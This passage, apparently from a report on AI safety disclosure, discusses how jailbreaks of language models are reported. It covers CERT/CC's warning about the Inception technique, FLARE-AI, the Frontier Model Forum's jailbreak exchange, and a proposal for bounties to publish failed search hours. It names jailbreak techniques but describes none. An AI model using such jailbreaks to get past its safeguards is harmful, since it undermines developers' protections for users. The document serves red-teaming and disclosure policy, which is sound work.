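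The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has done similar work for software since 1988. In 2025 it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a warning about two techniques that worked on services from several companies. In July 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, academics at six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, open-source software that passes reports of AI flaws straight to CERT/CC. A researcher could file one report instead of finding a contact at each company. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

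One of the two techniques in CERT/CC's 2025 warning was called Inception. The IEEE Spectrum author says a jailbreak of the same name still worked on Claude in November 2026. If it is the same technique, a public warning from a respected clearing house had not led to a permanent fix after about 19 months. A clearing house can inform developers and the public, but it can't make a developer act without an enforced deadline.

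The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its member AI companies have shared collections of jailbreaks under a confidential agreement, and that the Forum plans a trial with companies outside it. This exchange can help developers block a technique before attackers try it on their models, but it doesn't correct the public record because outsiders can't see the findings or how many there were. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish at least how much its members use the exchange.

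### Reporting failed attempts

The proposed clearing house would publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Those statistics would be a big improvement, but they wouldn't include how much testers had searched each model for jailbreaks. A popular model would probably have more reports than an obscure one even if it were much safer, which would give its developer a reason to discourage testers.

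Publishing how long the search took to first succeed would correct much of this. In the Bayesian example, a reader who learns only that someone broke a model within 1,000 hours of searching should put the chance that the model is weak at 91%. If the report adds that the first success came at the very end of the 1,000 hours, the chance is under 1%, because a weak model would almost certainly have broken much earlier.

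Organisers of bounty programmes could supply these figures most easily, because they know how many people took part and how many submissions failed, and could ask participants to log their hours. Publishing the totals wouldn't reveal any jailbreak techniques. Medical researchers register trials before they start, which makes it harder to hide the disappointing ones. A developer could likewise announce each bounty in advance and commit to publishing the result, whatever it is.

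However, a developer could easily inflate the hours by inviting thousands of beginners and advertising the total, much as unskilled participants lower the success rate per message in Gray Swan's competitions. Developers would need to break the figures down by testers' experience and access. The version of the safeguards also matters. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier bounty that tested classifiers the company had not yet deployed publicly, so failures there revealed little about the product customers were using at the time.

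Failed attempts are hardest to collect from independent researchers, who gain nothing from writing them up and can't be required to. A clearing house could accept short records of failed attempts and give credit for them, or pay a small fixed sum for a well-documented search regardless of its outcome. Paying for the search would also remove some of the pressure to find a jailbreak.
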